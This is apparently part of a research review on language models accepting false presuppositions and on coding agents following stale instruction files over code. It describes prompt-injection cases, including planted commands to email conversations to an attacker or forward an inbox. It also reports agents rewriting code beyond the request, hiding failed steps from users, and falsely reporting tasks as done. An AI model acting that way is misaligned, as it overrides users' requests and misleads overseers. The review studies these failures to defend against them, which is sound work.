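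How firmly the assumption is worded also matters, at least when the model can work out the answer itself. *SemVerBench* (2026) added a hedged hint, "I think the answer is...", to 61 of its hardest questions about which versions of a software package satisfy a given rule. A wrong hint typically changed no more than two answers, while a correct hint in the same wording raised one Claude Sonnet model's score from 67% to 97%. The models evidently checked the hint against the rule. Nobody can check the location of the Sphinx from the question alone, so the result doesn't separate the effect of hedging from the effect of having a checkable answer.

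### Triggers matter less than plausibility

If presupposing a falsehood makes a model less likely to reject it, the choice of trigger (the word or phrase that carries the presupposition) might matter. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tests this with 1,104 German questions, each of which falsely places a politician at another party's conference. One asks whether the audience applauded when Janine Wissler, of the left-wing party Die Linke, stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD. The word "stopped" presupposes that there was a magic show.

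The researchers used 23 triggers of seven types, from verbs such as "regret" to possessives and words such as "during". They put each trigger in a plain question, a negated one and one with "possibly". They also varied the parties and made the activity either likely at a conference, such as a speech, or unlikely, such as karaoke. Three models answered every question three times, and people read the answers. GPT-4o rejected 84% of the false presuppositions, Llama-3-8B 16% and Mistral-7B 2%. (The running text of the article gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but according to its table of results that is the share Llama accepted.)

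The type of wording that introduced the false assumption had no consistent effect. GPT-4o's rejection rate ranged from 74% for possessives to 90% for verbs of stopping and starting, but these differences mostly disappeared after controlling for the other factors. Adding negation or "possibly" made no difference to GPT-4o's rejection rate, which is consistent with it correctly handling the fact that neither changes what a sentence presupposes. They did affect Llama, which rejected 21% of the falsehoods in plain questions and 9% in questions with "possibly".

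The content of the falsehood mattered more than its wording. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the likely scenarios and only 2% of the unlikely ones. It rejected about 92% of the questions in which a politician moved between the centre-right CDU and the AfD, but 70% of those that paired Die Linke with the centre-left SPD, which are closer to each other politically. Singh's team found that people also accommodate implausible presuppositions less readily. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a model to object, because the model more readily accepts falsehoods that sound ordinary, such as the existence of a folder called tests/ifds.

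### What models infer from "if" sentences

A model can only object to a presupposition if it works out what the presupposition is. In simple sentences this is fairly easy, but inside an "if" sentence linguists disagree about the right answer. An example is "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife." On Heim's account, the hearer first adds the "if" part to the context, and "his wife" then requires that Theo has a wife in every situation that remains. With A for "Theo hates sonnets" and p for "Theo has a wife", the condition is

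C ∩ A ⊆ p

This is weaker than C ⊆ p because it requires only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. But people who hear the sentence conclude that he has a wife whether or not he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem.

Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, gave four small models an "if" sentence and tested whether they could decide if a second sentence, such as "Theo has a wife", followed from it. RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave the human answer on all 900 original examples. But the human answer was always that the second sentence followed, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored just as well.

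The researchers then altered the sentences so that the inference no longer held. For example, "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" gives no reason to think that Matt has a wetsuit. Without further training, the models recognized only 24 to 52% of such cases. The researchers conclude that the models respond more to a trigger's position in the sentence than to its meaning. The two newest models tested had only one billion parameters each, so this may not hold for larger models.

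*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5, with 120 people. The people and models read sentences such as "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit", and a version in which Sara will bring her wetsuit if she likes coffee. They rated from 0 to 7 how likely it was that the person had a wetsuit. People gave lower ratings when the "if" part had nothing to do with the possession. GPT-5 gave both of these sentences a 6. When the sentences came without background information, its average rating was 5.83 for relevant "if" parts and 6.53 for irrelevant ones, the opposite of the human pattern.

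Qwen2.5-7B's ratings matched people's most closely, but it did worst on a checklist of sound reasoning about presupposition. A close match with human ratings is therefore poor evidence that a model reaches its ratings the way people do. The researchers see GPT-5's equal ratings as a sign that the model's ratings depend on the word "her" and not on whether coffee is related to wetsuits.

A more charitable interpretation of GPT-5's ratings is that it identified the presupposition correctly and accepted it as true, while people were less confident because the sentence was odd. People and models were both told to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable, and such a speaker wouldn't mention Sara's wetsuit unless she had one. If this interpretation is right, a capable model may be vulnerable to false presuppositions even though it detects them well.

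### Three reasons for a missed challenge

A model may write the report on the Sphinx without objecting because it hasn't learned which side of the Nile the Sphinx is on. It may have learned this but miss the assumption in the request. Or it may have learned the fact, recognize the assumption and still write the report as asked. Teaching the model more facts would help only in the first case.

The neutral questions in the five-level study roughly test whether a model knows a claim is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning disagreed with 84.0% of false claims when the question was neutral and 58.8% when the user demanded a report. So, apart from some random variation between runs, the model disagreed with at least 25% of the false claims when asked neutrally but not when the user demanded a report, and ignorance can't explain those failures. Ignorance probably explains more of the failures on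 science, where the same model disagreed with 48.6% of false claims across all five levels, compared with 75.8% for the Wikipedia claims.

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether models knew each of a set of facts, namely the stated positions of four German parties on issues from the 2024 European election. For each position they asked two direct questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with the correct answer "no". They also asked loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the truth. For example, the AfD supports permanent border controls between EU states, but they asked whether voters resented the fact that it didn't. Llama-3-8B replied that there were signs of anger among voters about this.

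The models answered each question three times, so a model had six chances to get a fact right in the direct form. Someone guessing yes or no would get all six right only once in 64 attempts, so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that the model knows the fact. GPT-4o rejected the false version all three times on only 52.69% of the loaded questions whose facts it had answered perfectly in the direct form. On the other 47%, it knew the fact but didn't reliably correct the user, though these include questions on which it rejected the falsehood once or twice, or gave a vague answer.

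GPT-4o accepted false presuppositions less often when it scored higher on direct questions about the fact. When at most one of its six direct answers was right, it accepted the false presupposition all three times in 85% of cases. A higher score helped Mistral-7B less, and even with all six answers right, it most often accepted the falsehood every time. Llama-3-8B mostly gave answers too vague to classify, whatever its score.

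Overall, GPT-4o rejected 38% of the false presuppositions in this study, compared with 84% in the study of party conferences. This is probably because a party could easily hold the position that the question wrongly gives it, while a magic show at a rival's conference is absurd. GPT-4o also got 90% of the direct questions right when the correct answer was yes, but only 64% when it was no. The researchers compare this gap to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same numbers.

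These two studies cover models released in April and May 2024, so their percentages should not be applied to current systems. Later models still accept some false assumptions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20% of the false premises in questions about the news and GPT-5 accepted 64%, although both could search for evidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises in April 2026. The questions differ too much to rank these systems against each other or against GPT-4o.

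The German design shows whether a model has the fact, but it doesn't distinguish failing to extract the assumption from extracting it and accepting it anyway. In the conference questions, the likely and unlikely versions differed by only a few words and had the same triggers, yet GPT-4o rejected 94% of the unlikely falsehoods and 74% of the likely ones. It could extract the presupposition from a sentence of that form, so failed extraction is a poor explanation for the 20-point gap. The model may have lacked the fact, since nobody publishes lists of conferences where a politician did not speak.

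To separate all three explanations, researchers need to ask about the same fact in three separate conversations. One question is direct, such as "Which side of the Nile is the Sphinx on?" Another shows the model the loaded query and asks what it takes for granted. The last conversation contains only the loaded query. A model that accepts the falsehood there fits one of these patterns:

| Direct question | Asked what the query assumes | Most likely explanation |
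|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Either result | It lacks the fact |
| Right | Misses the assumption | It fails to extract the assumption |
| Right | Names the assumption | It has both and goes along |

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) already has prompts for the middle step, one to list a question's presuppositions and another to judge whether each is true. The design also needs a matching query with a true assumption, in this case that the Sphinx is west of the Nile, because otherwise a model that objects to everything would appear to catch false assumptions perfectly. Lachenmaier and Sieker's team collected answers to true versions but did not analyse them.

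The middle question needs careful wording. Asking a model whether a question is sound encourages it to agree, just as the loaded query does. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which uses false assumptions from real questions, Qwen2.5-7B rated nearly everything as sound, giving sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with false premises 0.84. Asking for a list of assumptions avoids this problem, but it draws attention to something the model might have missed, as when Zhao and colleagues asked agents about a second matching record. A correct list shows that the model can extract the assumption, but the model may not have done so while answering.

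Measurements inside a model can also help test whether its errors come from ignorance. In 25 of the 29 Minerva errors that Davide and Collovà examined, the true answer was among the ten strongest candidate words at some inner layer. Most of these errors therefore don't look like plain ignorance.

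## Why instruction files prevail over the code they describe

A coding agent can check a claim by opening the files the claim is about, while a model answering the question about the Sphinx has to catch the falsehood from memory. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents' source code, found three whose built-in prompts include an instruction to read code before editing it. Yet when an instruction file prescribes one convention and the existing code uses another, agents usually follow the instruction file, even after reading the code.

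### From a description to an order

Xu and Wu trace this to the way each source reaches the model, starting with the wording. "Use print() for progress messages" began as a description of the code, but it still reads as an order after the team switches to logging.

The agent's software then delivers the line as an instruction. Claude Code prefaces the file's contents by telling the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly. Codex CLI labels the contents as instructions but adds no such emphasis.

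The code's calls to logging, by contrast, reach the model only when the agent opens a file, so they arrive as tool output, in the same kind of message as a web page.

The last step is training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed the instruction hierarchy, the trained ranking that puts tool output last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's later version, which adds a rank for developers who build on its models:

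system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool

where ≻ means "takes priority over". They define the ranking as a procedure that starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and works downwards. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Each instruction removes responses from the set the agent is permitted to give, much as each accepted proposition removes situations from the context set. But conflicting instructions can't leave the set of permitted responses empty, because an instruction that contradicts a higher-ranked one does not apply.

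Suppose the user message contains the line about print(), so the remaining responses all use print(). If a web page then contains an instruction to use logging, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the page. The project's existing code is not an instruction, so it supplies no set C and removes no responses, however many calls to logging it contains.

This differs slightly from Xu and Wu's account, in which the model favors the file over the code because the file has higher priority. The hierarchy ranks instructions and was not meant to make models doubt facts in tool output. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night. One search result contains an instruction to email the conversation to an attacker, and another gives the score, 121–105. The model should ignore the instruction and report the score. Anthropic's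 *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that Claude should treat instructions in tool results as information but may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool.

The published training data doesn't directly cover a stale line in an instruction file either. Each task in *IH-Challenge* pairs a higher-ranked instruction with a conflicting message written by an attacking model, and a program checks whether the response still satisfies the higher-ranked instruction. The other training sets reviewed in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also use conflicts between instructions. If this training makes a command prevail over code that contradicts it, the model must be generalizing from conflicts between instructions. Ordinary training to follow instructions could have the same effect.

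Xu and Wu also cite *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which placed conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's context. Across nine model builds, rules in system prompts, project files and user messages generally prevailed over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions). This again compares instructions only with each other, so it doesn't show what agents do when instructions conflict with code.

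### Forty projects with contradictory files

Based on their account, Xu and Wu predicted that agents would follow a stale file even after noticing that the code contradicted it, but would follow the code if told to give it precedence.

The experiment used 40 small, purpose-built Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between conventions, such as whether to use print or logging, and whether to use an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) or plain strings. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed the other. The request described only what the feature should do.

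The choices covered 16 kinds of convention, and each kind appeared in both directions. For example, some projects had logging in the code and print in the instruction file, and others had the reverse, so a model that preferred logging would not favour either source overall. This matters because models follow rules less reliably when the rules go against their habits. All 12 models that Huang and colleagues tested did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on such rules than on rules overall.

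The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each worked on every project four times, twice with an extra sentence that gave the code precedence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified the choices in the new code, and a separate model checked whether each final reply mentioned a conflict.

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%, so Claude Code's emphatic preamble is not necessary for the effect.

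Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. In one reply, it noted that four existing modules "still use logging" and listed three other conventions that "go against CLAUDE.md". The agent had evidently read the code and believed what it saw. It treated the mismatch as a fault in the code, so doubt about tool output can't explain why it followed the file.

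Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment, and in the other 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file. Those 20 runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed for 17 of the 20 runs. In one project the agent had replaced an enumeration called Column with string constants, so the original tests could no longer import Column.

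These rewrites go beyond accommodation. Talking about the flat tire in Thomason's example doesn't change whether it is flat, but a coding agent can make a false statement about the code true by changing the code.

The results don't quite fit a strict ranking of the file over the code. On two of the 16 kinds of convention, the handling of money and of configuration, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices, possibly because modules pass these values to each other. A new module that stores prices as decimal dollars won't work with old ones that expect whole cents, but a module that prints its messages can run beside one that logs them.

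The 90.1% figure measures how often the instruction file prevailed over the code, not how often the agent was wrong. Xu and Wu treat the file as out of date, but a project partway through a migration would look much the same. Claude Code's phrase "still use logging" fits that reading, and if a migration was underway, it was right to follow the file. The rewrites are harder to defend, because the request was only for a new feature and most of the rewrites broke working code.

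### What one added sentence shows

The extra sentence went into the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of one person's projects. The sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices matching the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
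|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Xu and Wu take this as support for their mechanism, because a statement about precedence changed the outcome while the stale line kept its wording and its place in the context. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the statement is itself an order to follow the code and agents obey orders.

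Recency probably doesn't explain why the agents obeyed the sentence over the stale line. Both products put the user-level file, which contained the sentence, before the project file, which contained the stale line, in the same message. Anthropic says this order gives project rules higher priority, but adds that Claude may choose arbitrarily when two rules conflict. If the agents had chosen by position, the stale line would have had the advantage.

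However, the added sentence specifically covers cases where a file and the code disagree, while the stale line covers progress messages in general. A person given both would probably apply the added sentence too, without having any view about the rank of tool output. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction can reverse the behaviour, but not whether the type of message caused the original behaviour.

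Researchers could test this directly by moving the stale line, word for word, from the instruction file to an ordinary document that the agent opens while working. The line and the code would then both arrive as tool output. If the line prevails because of the type of message it arrives in, it should lose much of its advantage.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* before Xu and Wu published. They put ten engineering rules in a workspace file called STYLE.md, and the existing modules contradicted either four of the rules or all ten. The tasks apparently included an instruction to reread the file, so the agents probably received the rules as tool output, like the code. The agents still followed the written rule on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when the rule was the worse practice, such as dividing money into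 floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

This result counts against an explanation based purely on message type, but not against a broader one based on authority, because telling an agent to read a standard may give the standard some of the speaker's authority. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, a user who asks for a feature implicitly wants the agent to respect README and AGENTS files, even when their text arrives through a tool. It's also possible that a rule in English is easier to apply than a pattern the agent has to infer from code, or that the order in which the agent reads the two matters. Mohammadi and colleagues say their experiment can't separate these explanations.

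### When there is no file at all

Mohammadi and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure the harm done by a wrong standard. The existing code used the better practice throughout. Some agents had a standard that agreed with the code, some had no standard, and some had one that prescribed the worse practice. Ten trials in each condition produced 3,385 decisions.

| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better practice |
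|---|---|
| Code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| Code alone | 33% |
| Code and a standard that prescribed the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. That follows for conventions like these if nobody is available to correct the file. Correcting it would be better than deleting the standard.

The middle figure also bears on Xu and Wu's explanation. With no instruction to the contrary, agents used the better practice in only a third of their decisions, although every example in the code showed it. Existing code apparently has little influence on agents even when nothing outranks it. If Xu and Wu's sentence had merely cancelled the file's priority, their agents might have followed the code about a third of the time, but they did so in 91.4% of choices. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison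 is rough, but it suggests that the sentence worked mainly by instructing the agents to imitate the code.

### What the ranking protects

Even if the ranking contributes to the problem, weakening it to put the code and the file on equal terms could make models more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that a model will read. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward every email in the inbox to the message's sender. A model that gives all text the same standing may obey.

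Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to text containing a planted command as though the command weren't there. Its defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%. Its robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. The training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests.

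Guo and colleagues found similar benefits in GPT-5 Mini. Its average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. However, its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model slightly less often, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

Coding agents need instruction files to take precedence over code because a project contains text from many people, including outside contributors and the developers of the packages it uses. Suppose a comment in a downloaded package reads "this project now uploads its test logs to the address below". If text in code could override the instruction file, anyone able to add such a comment could redirect the agent.

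Xu and Wu's sentence avoids most of this danger because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The code gains influence only through an instruction, and only over conventions. But the sentence also has drawbacks. If a team edited its instruction file to introduce logging, agents would copy the old print calls. Or the file might forbid writing passwords to the log while several old modules do exactly that, and an agent could mistake this for a convention. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source, so they did not measure how often the sentence would mislead an agent when the file is right. The second half of the sentence limits the damage, since both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs that included it.

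### Rules and descriptions

Another approach keeps the ranking but distinguishes rules from descriptions. Xu and Wu contrast "Run the tests before you commit", a rule the agent should follow, with "We use print for progress messages", a description it can compare with the code. They suggest training models to make this comparison.

If the code contradicts a description in an instruction file, the description is false, but if it contradicts a rule, the rule may be sound and somebody may have broken it. As with Lewis's two rules, the developers have the authority to set requirements, but they can't make a description of the code true by declaring it.

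Instruction files rarely separate facts from rules. Anthropic advises users to limit CLAUDE.md to "facts Claude should hold in every session", but its list of such facts includes "always do X" rules. One line can also contain both. Xu and Wu found that for 13 days after Supabase, an open-source database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file still described the dashboard as using React 18 and instructed agents to skip React 19 patterns. The only justification for that rule is the claim that the dashboard used React 18, which anyone could check against the installed version.

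| Line | What an agent can check | What happens to the line if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| We use print for progress messages | Whether the modules use print | It is false, and there is nothing left to follow |
| The dashboard uses React 18, so skip React 19 patterns | The installed version | The rule loses its reason |
| Run the tests before you commit | Whether there are tests | The rule still expresses a wish, but nobody can carry it out |
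| Never write passwords to the log | Whether existing code does so | The rule stands, and the code needs fixing |
| Use print() for progress messages | Whether the modules use print | It may be a stale description or a new rule |

The last row is the hard one, and Xu and Wu's agents had to decide about lines like it. An agent can find the mismatch by reading the modules, but they don't show which side the team would want to keep. The project's version history often helps. If someone replaced print with logging after the line was written, the line is probably stale. If the line is newer than the code, the team has probably adopted a new convention. When the history is inconclusive, only someone on the team can say which to keep.

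Developers sometimes do the reverse and word a rule as a description. According to its description, the editing tool in OpenCode, another coding agent, will return an error if the agent edits a file it hasn't read. *Harness Engineering* found no such check in the tool's source code. The claim is false, but an agent that believes it will read files before editing them, which is presumably what the developers wanted. An agent that tested the claim and dismissed it would lose this useful habit.

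An agent can check a description against tool output without treating that output as instructions. When it looks up the React version, it uses a file as evidence, just as the model in the basketball example uses a search result to find the score. The Model Spec also doesn't require the agent to follow a stale line, since it excludes instructions "suspected to be mistaken". An attacker could still plant false evidence, so the agent has to consider where a file came from, as it does with anything it reads.

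File paths are among the easiest descriptions to check, because a folder either exists or doesn't. Agents treat them less uniformly than they treat conventions. Across the three real cases that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, agents acted on the outdated path in anywhere from none to nearly all of the runs.

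## What agents do with an outdated path or command

The harm that outdated paths can do depends partly on how many there are. Xu and Wu cite two figures from earlier studies, though neither measures how many instructions are wrong. A checker flagged possibly stale references to code in 23.0% of 356 public repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). In 441 company repositories, developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them.

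### How common stale lines are

The 23.0% figure in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) comes from DOCER, a checker built for README files. DOCER picks out words that look like code, such as function names and file paths, and searches the source for each one. It counts a name as stale if the name was in the source when developers first committed the instruction file but is missing now. Of 18,048 names, 230 were stale, and these were spread over 82 repositories.

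One of the two researchers read 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be genuine. Twelve were false alarms, such as ordinary English words that had once appeared in the source, and 6 were unclear. At least half of the 82 repositories had only one flagged name, so a fair number of them may have no real problem. But the method also misses any reference that developers added in a later edit. Treude and Baltes regard the 23.0% as a sign that existing checkers work on these files, not as a precise estimate.

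The 73.8% comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which counts instruction files along with others, such as tool settings, saved commands and definitions of specialized agents. Only 217 of the 441 repositories had any of these files. The study covered about 14 months, so some files had little time to need a change, and a file that nobody has edited may still be correct. Still, the figure suggests that once a line goes wrong, it may stay wrong for a long time.

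The largest count of actual errors is in Ghimire and Damian (2026), *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* They checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. They couldn't find 5.3% of these paths, but in a sample of the missing ones, only 42% were real errors. The rest included placeholders, files that a build generates, and text that wasn't a path in the project. They therefore estimate that about 2.2% of the paths are wrong, compared with 3.5% in README files.

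About 56% of the real errors were wrong from the start. Some named folders in a planned layout that nobody built, and others seem to be invented. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes the problem of "init fossilization", where developers let a command such as `/init` draft the file and never review it. Drafting by agents may not be the main cause, though. Ghimire and Damian's checker couldn't find 4.9% of the paths in files first committed with visible help from an agent, compared with 5.5% in the rest.

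The other 44% of errors were stale. When a path disappeared, someone corrected or deleted the line that mentioned it in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit as the move. The lines they missed tended to stay, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the researchers looked. 6.8% of projects had at least one. Xu and Wu found one even in the project for Codex CLI, a coding agent, where an instruction to update a deleted document stayed for 24 days before anyone corrected it.

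### Three real lines, each in three versions

Mehtiyev and colleagues tested what agents do with outdated instructions that have stayed in a file. They searched active GitHub projects with working tests for instructions that named a path the developers had since moved. Three lines met all their requirements, and each had stayed in its file through later edits.

| Project | What the stale line gives | When the code moved | Later edits that kept the line |
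|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow | A command for running one group of tests | July 2026 | 2 |
| cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models | The file that holds one of its interfaces | February 2026 | 13 |
| aghub, a program written in Rust | Steps for adding a component, including the folder to use | March 2026 | 4 |

The researchers planted 22 small bugs in these projects that the projects' own tests could detect. The agent received only a bug report and the instruction files Claude Code loaded automatically. Half of the reports named the faulty function, and half described only the general area. Each bug was tested with three versions of the instruction file, in which the line was stale, corrected or missing, while the code and the report stayed the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each worked on every pairing of bug and file version five to seven times, for 732 runs in total.

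The next table counts the runs in which the agent ran, read or wrote anything at the old path.

| Project | Stale line | Corrected line | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

### Why the task made the difference

The rates differ so much because only some tasks needed the path or command in the line. Every pyflow task ends with running the tests, and the file gives a command for that. Sonnet copied the command in full in 35 of its 40 runs.

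None of the cog tasks needed the file named in the stale line. The researchers chose such tasks to see whether a false line would distract an agent working right beside the old path. The agents weren't distracted; they reached the right file within two calls and never looked for the old one. This doesn't show that agents are suspicious of outdated locations, because they might have believed the line if they had needed the file.

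The aghub tasks show the effect most clearly because agents' need for the line varied within one project. Agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the report mentioned only that something was wrong in the area the line describes, compared with 16 of 40 when it named the function. This resembles Madiraju's finding that models readily use an invented price when a calculation requires one.

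But need doesn't explain every case. Sonnet accounted for 12 of those 16 runs, and in them it searched the old folder even though the report named the module that now contains the function. Haiku usually searched the project for the function's name and so avoided the old folder.

Three lines are too few to separate the effect of the kind of instruction from the effects of the project and its tasks. A stale location might mislead agents as often as a stale command if the task required them to use that location.

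### Removing the line and guessing the old path

Correcting the line kept agents away from the old path in every run, but removing it sometimes didn't. In 20 aghub runs, agents looked in the old folder even though no file mentioned it any more. They had guessed from the structure of the code that the core package would contain a folder of that name, a sensible guess because the developers had once put it there.

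All 20 guesses followed reports that described only the general area. Agents given such reports went to the old folder in half of the 40 runs without the stale line and in nearly every run with it, so the line was not the only reason they went there. An old path tends to be plausible because it fitted the project when someone chose it, so an agent can guess it without reading it anywhere.

### A test run with no tests

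In only 2 of the 133 runs that used an old path did the agent cite the instruction file before its first call to that path. Agents never opened the file, because Claude Code had already loaded it. Their silence about the source is weak evidence of credulity, since they had seen no sign of a problem yet and developers don't usually say where a documented command came from when they run it. The agents' behavior after the path failed is more informative.

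In one example, the researchers reversed a condition in the pyflow code, which made one test fail. Sonnet found and fixed the bug with the same three calls (a search, a read and an edit) under every version of the file, and only its check afterwards differed.

| Tool calls | Stale line | Corrected line | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing this bug | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking the fix | 3 | 1 | 2 |
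| Total for this bug | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Sonnet's average over all eight pyflow bugs | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Haiku's average over all eight pyflow bugs | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |

(The averages use the median number of calls for each bug.)

With the stale line, Sonnet ran the documented command on the missing folder. Pytest ran no tests and returned an error code to signal failure, but Sonnet had passed the output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. The shell normally reports the result of the last program in such a chain, and `tail` had worked, so the call counted as a success. The visible output still showed that no tests had run, and Sonnet made two more attempts before it had a real check.

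In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one call at the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. Haiku also discarded the error messages in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of its fix tested nothing. An agent that runs the command will discover that the folder is missing only if it can see the failure and pays attention to it.

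The measured effect was small and uncertain. Sonnet made two more calls with the outdated line than with the corrected one, an increase of about a third. The researchers call this result exploratory because it doesn't hold up once they correct for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any effect.

Sonnet's average was just as high when the file gave no test command at all, since Sonnet then had to find its own way of running the tests. Many of the extra calls may therefore come from lacking a working command rather than from having a wrong one. Mohammadi and colleagues found that deleting an outdated coding standard was better than keeping it, but deleting the stale test command did not reduce the number of calls Sonnet needed.

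### Why success rates hide the problem

Agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the stale line, 240 of 244 with the corrected line and 242 of 244 with no line. These results alone show no harm from the stale lines.

An outdated path affects how the agent reaches a fix but, unlike a stale coding convention, doesn't end up in the code. For four of the pyflow bugs, all 15 of Sonnet's runs across the three versions produced exactly the same code change, so comparing the finished work wouldn't reveal the problem. Counting how often agents test their work would also miss it, because an empty run counts as a check if the log records only "ran pytest".

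The bugs were also small. On harder bugs, an agent that mistook an empty test run for a pass could submit a broken fix, which would lower success rates. The pyflow runs can't show how often that would happen.

### Recovering without telling anyone

After going to an old path, agents found the right place in 130 of 133 runs, typically two calls later. In 98 of those 130 runs, they searched the repository first.

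| Project and model | Runs that used the old path | Found the right place | Named the problem in the final message | Proposed or made a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, Haiku | 38 | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| pyflow, Sonnet | 40 | 40 | 17 | 0 |
| aghub, Haiku | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| aghub, Sonnet | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

The agents told the user about the mismatch in only 21 of the 133 runs. Sonnet accounted for 17 of these, all on pyflow tasks where the bug report named the faulty function. Sonnet usually ran the outdated command in these tasks while checking its fix. When the bug report was vague, it ran the command at the start to reproduce the bug, and it didn't mention the missing folder at the end of any of those 20 runs.

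Agents usually explain in their final message how they checked their work, so a problem with the check fits there, while a detour before the fix is easy to leave out. That would explain the difference, but each bug had only one type of report, so some other feature of the bugs could be the cause.

Agents also noticed more than they reported. Haiku often remarked while working on aghub that the folders didn't match CLAUDE.md, but only one of its final messages mentioned this. It did point out other outdated parts of the file in 22 of its 120 aghub runs across all three versions, often adding that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug.

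That is a defensible reason for not editing the file, since the user had asked only for a bug fix, but it doesn't justify staying silent about a line that had just failed. No agent proposed the one-line correction to the file, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

### When the old way still appears to work

The agents in these runs recovered because a missing folder can't return what they were looking for. Some outdated instructions give no such signal.

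In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated services, including a calendar, whose tools changed between two tasks. In one case, an agent scheduled an event and listed the participants in a field called `attendees`. The field's name then changed to `guests`, and the new tool description showed this, but the agent used `attendees` again. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants. The agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

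The study tested six models. When the documentation was complete, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent reported that it had done the task. The outdated information was the agent's own earlier call rather than a line in an instruction file, but the same failure appeared when the experience came from memory files and saved skills. Checking what the service had stored solved the problem but more than doubled the number of model calls.

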